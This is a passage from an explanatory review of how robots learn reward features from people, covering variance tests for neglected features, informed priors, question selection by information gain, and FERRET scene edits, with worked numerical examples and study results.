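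Merker and colleagues derived these expectations by simulating a demonstrator for every possible subset of attended features and repeatedly drawing ten demonstrations at a time to see how much each feature varied. The robot then compares the variance in a real person's demonstrations with the simulated values for attended and neglected features. If the observed variance is eight times as likely for a neglected feature as for an attended one, the robot flags the feature unless its prior odds against neglect were more than eight to one.

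The variance test can't distinguish Ana from Fay, because both produce a wide spread. To avoid pointless questions, the robot first asks a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. It then tells the person, for example, that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it fits the weights, it assumes high attention to the flagged features in the new demonstrations and low attention to them in the old ones. For the other features, it assumes the reverse.

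The language model's filter won't detect that Fay doesn't care about laptops if most people do. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

Changing circumstances would cause another problem. Suppose Ben carefully steers around a hot stove but moves straight over a cold one. His distance from the stove will vary widely across the demonstrations, so the test could flag the feature he was most careful about. The simulations didn't include this case, because nothing like the stove's heat varied in them. Even if the robot asked for more demonstrations, its reward would still give stove distance the same weight at every temperature.

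#### Results with simulated and real teachers

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more that focused on what the robot asked about. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the average true reward of the 20 test movements it ranked highest, rescaled by the range of true rewards in the test set.

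When the teacher had neglected one feature, the method beat asking about random features in all four cases. It also did better when the teacher had neglected two features, but how much better depended on which two. Neglecting the cup's height over the table did little harm to begin with, because movements that did well on the other three features also tended to keep the cup low.

Twelve people then taught a real Franka robot arm. The researchers told them that the robot should learn to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and to stay away from the laptop and people. Before asking for demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, showed its current best movement, or named the neglected feature. Adding the new demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but lowered it by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its movement.

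However, the robot used the attention factors only when it had named the feature. Without these factors, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature also lowered the score, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the factors in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the robot knowing which feature to learn about, and less from better demonstrations. Naming the feature is still useful, because otherwise the robot would have to infer which feature the person was focusing on.

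When the robot's request named a feature, people became less consistent about the other features, which suggests that they were concentrating on the named one. But they also became less consistent with each other about the named feature. In the task about distance to the person, the standard deviation of that distance across participants was 0.099 when the robot named it and 0.022 when it gave no guidance. Some participants thought they should show a safe working distance, while others thought they should keep the arm as far away as possible.

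The contextual feature query leaves the same thing unspecified, but the resulting variation is part of what the robot is meant to learn. In the demonstration study, the variation was noise because the researchers had set the objectives.

The study found no reliable difference in workload, and participants did not clearly prefer any condition. Five preferred a named feature, five preferred seeing the robot's movement and two preferred no guidance.

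### Comparisons about what the demonstrations missed

Asking for more demonstrations means asking someone to repeat a task they have already struggled with. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues instead have the robot show two movements and ask which the person prefers. The robot uses its information about the earlier demonstrations to choose the question and to tell the person what to focus on.

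#### A starting belief with gaps in it

The robot begins with a belief about the weights from the demonstrations. For a neglected feature, this belief can be confidently wrong, and the first few comparisons then go towards undoing it. The proposed starting belief, called the informed prior, handles each feature according to how well the person taught it. With invented numbers, it might look like this, where the figure after ± is the standard deviation:

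| Feature | Belief from demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop (well taught) | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
| Distance to person (neglected) | 0.05 ± 0.1 | flat |
| Distance to apple (irrelevant) | 0.15 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.11 |

A flat prior favours no weight over any other, so everything the robot learns about the neglected feature comes from the new answers. For the apple, the robot queries a language model ten times about whether the feature matters. The more often the model answers that it doesn't, the more tightly the prior concentrates near zero. The ± 0.11 in the table corresponds to eight answers out of ten.

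#### Choosing a question by information gain

The robot then looks for the most informative question. Bıyık and colleagues proposed measuring this by information gain, which is how much the robot expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. The first term is how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

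Suppose the robot knows that Ben's weight on laptop distance is 1, and thinks that his weight on distance to a person is equally likely to be 0 or 3. It could ask him to compare positions A and B in three ways:

| Position A compared with B | Chance of picking A if the weight is 0 | If the weight is 3 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 farther from the laptop | 69% | 69% | 0 bits |
| 0.8 farther from the person | 50% | 92% | 0.16 bits |
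| 0.8 farther from the person and 0.8 nearer the laptop | 31% | 83% | 0.21 bits |

The comparison that changes only laptop distance is useless because Ben would answer it the same way with either weight. The best comparison makes him trade the two distances against each other. Averaged over the two weights, he picks A 57% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.985 bits. If the robot knew his weight, the average entropy would be 0.773 bits, so his answer gives the robot an expected 0.212 bits of information about his weight.

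Bıyık and colleagues proposed this measure because a popular alternative, volume removal, can favour questions that people can't answer. Volume removal gives the best possible score to a question that shows the same movement twice. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

With the informed prior, the robot is most uncertain about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them without a separate rule.

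#### Telling people what to focus on

Before asking its questions, the robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on that feature. It then interprets the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, setting the attention factor to zero for every other feature.

If the instruction leads Ben to ignore the laptop, the question that trades the two distances against each other yields 0.16 bits of information instead of 0.21, because he no longer compares the person's distance with anything. His answers soon show that he wants the robot to stay away from people, but only their consistency indicates how much he cares.

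The simulations show the same problem. When the teacher had neglected one feature, rewards learned with the instruction improved for a few questions and then got worse. Merker and colleagues explain that the learned weight on the flagged feature grows too large. Since they cap the overall size of the weights, the weights on the well-taught features then shrink. When the teacher had neglected two features, which people can still weigh against each other, the instruction made little difference.

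The contextual feature query avoids this problem because the robot doesn't use it to learn weights.

#### How much the informed prior helped

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in two simulated scenes, with 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The baseline also chose its questions by information gain but kept the belief from the demonstrations. On average, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the baseline after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten.

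The headline gain of "up to 30.8%" comes from a single combination after four questions, where the teacher had neglected both the robot's distance to a person and how much its utensil pointed at them. None of these gains involved the instruction to focus on a feature.

Much of the gain seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations wrongly suggested about the neglected features. A prior that corrected only the irrelevant features beat the baseline but did worse than the full version. The method can also discard good information. If the robot wrongly flags a well-taught feature, it resets that feature's weight and has a worse reward until the answers make up for the loss.

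#### The study with people

Twelve people then answered comparisons about a simulated robot carrying coffee. Each tried all four combinations of prior (ordinary or informed) and instruction (given or not). In each combination, they answered ten questions for a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten for one that had learned too little about the person.

After ten questions, both the informed prior and the instruction had significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Their separate effects were about equal, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of the two. The instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale of 0 to 100.

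The conditions favoured the method, because the researchers again told participants the objectives and the robot knew for certain which feature the teacher had neglected. The demonstrations came from a simulated teacher and were the same for everyone, so the small p-values show that the result is consistent across people but not that it would hold for other demonstrations. As in the July study, the instruction also changed how the robot interpreted the answers, and the results don't separate that change from the instruction's effect on participants.

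Some participants disliked focusing on one feature. One wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others, and another liked deciding how to balance the features. Overall rankings of the four versions did not differ reliably.

The 12-person study of contextual feature queries left open whether naming a feature makes comparisons easier, and this study is still the closest evidence on that question. Naming a feature does seem to help, at least when people know what the robot is supposed to do. But the participants were choosing the movement they preferred, so this study didn't test whether people can judge how well a movement respects a feature.

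### Changing the scene instead of the movement

A person can also correct a robot by pushing its arm. But if they push the hand away from a laptop, they also change its distance to everything else on the table. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the robot repeat the same movement while the person moves objects until the movement is acceptable. With invented distances in metres, the two corrections might look like this:

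| | Hand to laptop | Hand to cup |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| After moving the hand | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| After moving the laptop | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the person moves the hand, either object could be the reason for the correction, but if they move only the laptop, the cup's distance to the hand can't explain it.

The FERRET method extends the feature traces of Bobu and colleagues, in which a person guides the robot's hand from where a feature is strong to where it is weak. With FERRET, the person can also give a trace by making a series of changes to the scene in extended reality. The version that handled these changes best describes each object by its position relative to the hand, so moving a laptop half a metre to the left is equivalent to moving the hand half a metre to the right.

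#### The laptop, the cup and the lid

In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the traces moved the hand, every model failed to learn this and treated the whole area around both objects as bad. When the traces moved the laptop instead, the model with relative positions learned something close to the correct feature. Two other versions of FERRET, which work out the relations between objects on their own, marked too wide an area as bad. The original trace method never linked the feature to the laptop.

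In the other test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues provided traces in which the hand moved away from the laptop with an open cup, and an equal number with a closed cup that they marked as "no preference". The original method learned the same feature for both cups because it had no information about lids. The two versions that work out relations themselves had almost no error for the closed cup.

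This second test shows that FERRET's models can learn from context, but not that changing the scene teaches them about context, since only the hand moved. A person could teach the effect of the lid more directly by swapping an open cup for a closed one in extended reality. The "no preference" traces serve the same purpose as "equal" answers to contextual feature queries.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and left a user study to future work. They knew which feature each trace was supposed to teach, so their traces were probably cleaner than most people's would be. Moving the laptop also changes its distance to the cup, so someone who wanted to keep the laptop away from the cup might make the same edit as someone who wanted to keep the robot away from the laptop.

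### What each method needs and learns

| Method | What the person does | What stays fixed | Does it learn effects of context? | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual feature query | Picks the situation that better respects a named feature, or says "equal" | Nothing in the scene; only the question is limited to one feature | Yes, including gradual effects | Base features and a full description of the situation |
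| Requested demonstrations | Guides the arm while focusing on a named feature | Nothing | No | Features, first demonstrations and simulated variances |
| Directed comparisons | Picks the preferred movement while focusing on a named feature | Nothing in the scene; the formula drops the other features | No | Features, first demonstrations and a list of neglected features |
| Scene edits (FERRET) | Moves or changes objects until the movement is acceptable | The robot's movement | Possibly; the one test used an open or closed cup and moved only the hand | Object types and attributes, and a scene the person can edit |

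A robot could combine Merker and colleagues' two methods, which correct the weights, with the contextual feature query, which corrects the features. It could first calibrate stove distance, then use the informed prior to learn how much someone cares about it. This might also reduce the variance test's mistakes, because a calibrated stove distance would stay high whether Ben steered around a hot stove or moved over a cold one. Nobody seems to have tried this.

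FERRET is closer to the contextual feature query, since it also learns features and leaves the weights for later. But designers have to list attributes such as "open" or "hot" by hand. Each attribute is either present or absent, so a warm stove would need a finer description.

### Whether choosing questions could fill the gaps

Random contextual feature queries almost never showed a stove that was completely off or a full cup near the edge of the robot's reach, and the learned features were wrong in those cases. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest active learning as a remedy but did not test it.

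Training several networks on the same answers and asking about pairs where they disagree would probably help the robot with the full cup. With so few examples of full cups, the networks would probably disagree about how far a full cup should be from the laptop, so the robot would ask more about those cases. The closest evidence is from Laguna and colleagues' reward model for chatbots, which learned its concepts faster when a program selected the questions about them.

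The cold stove is a harder case. If the robot selects from randomly generated situations and the stove is on in all of them, no selection rule can find one where it is off. The networks might also all make the same error and treat a cold stove like a barely warm one. In *CRED* (2026), the robot selects the environment as well as the two movements it shows, which would solve the first problem but not the second. *CRED* selects environments to learn reward weights from ordinary preferences, so it doesn't test whether the approach works for calibrated features.

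The robot would also have to count "equal" as a possible answer when it calculates information gain. Suppose it thinks distance is as likely to matter as not at a cold stove. If distance doesn't matter, the person says "equal" 90% of the time. If it does, they pick the farther position 90% of the time. In each case, the remaining 10% is split evenly between the other two answers. The question's expected information gain is 0.67 bits. If the robot forces a choice, and people who would have said "equal" pick at random, the gain is only 0.17 bits. Leaving out "equal" would therefore make the robot undervalue questions that reveal when a feature is irrelevant.

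A simpler way to fix the cold stove problem is to set each condition to its lowest and highest values in some questions. The designer would need to know the range of the stove's heat, but not which features the heat affects.
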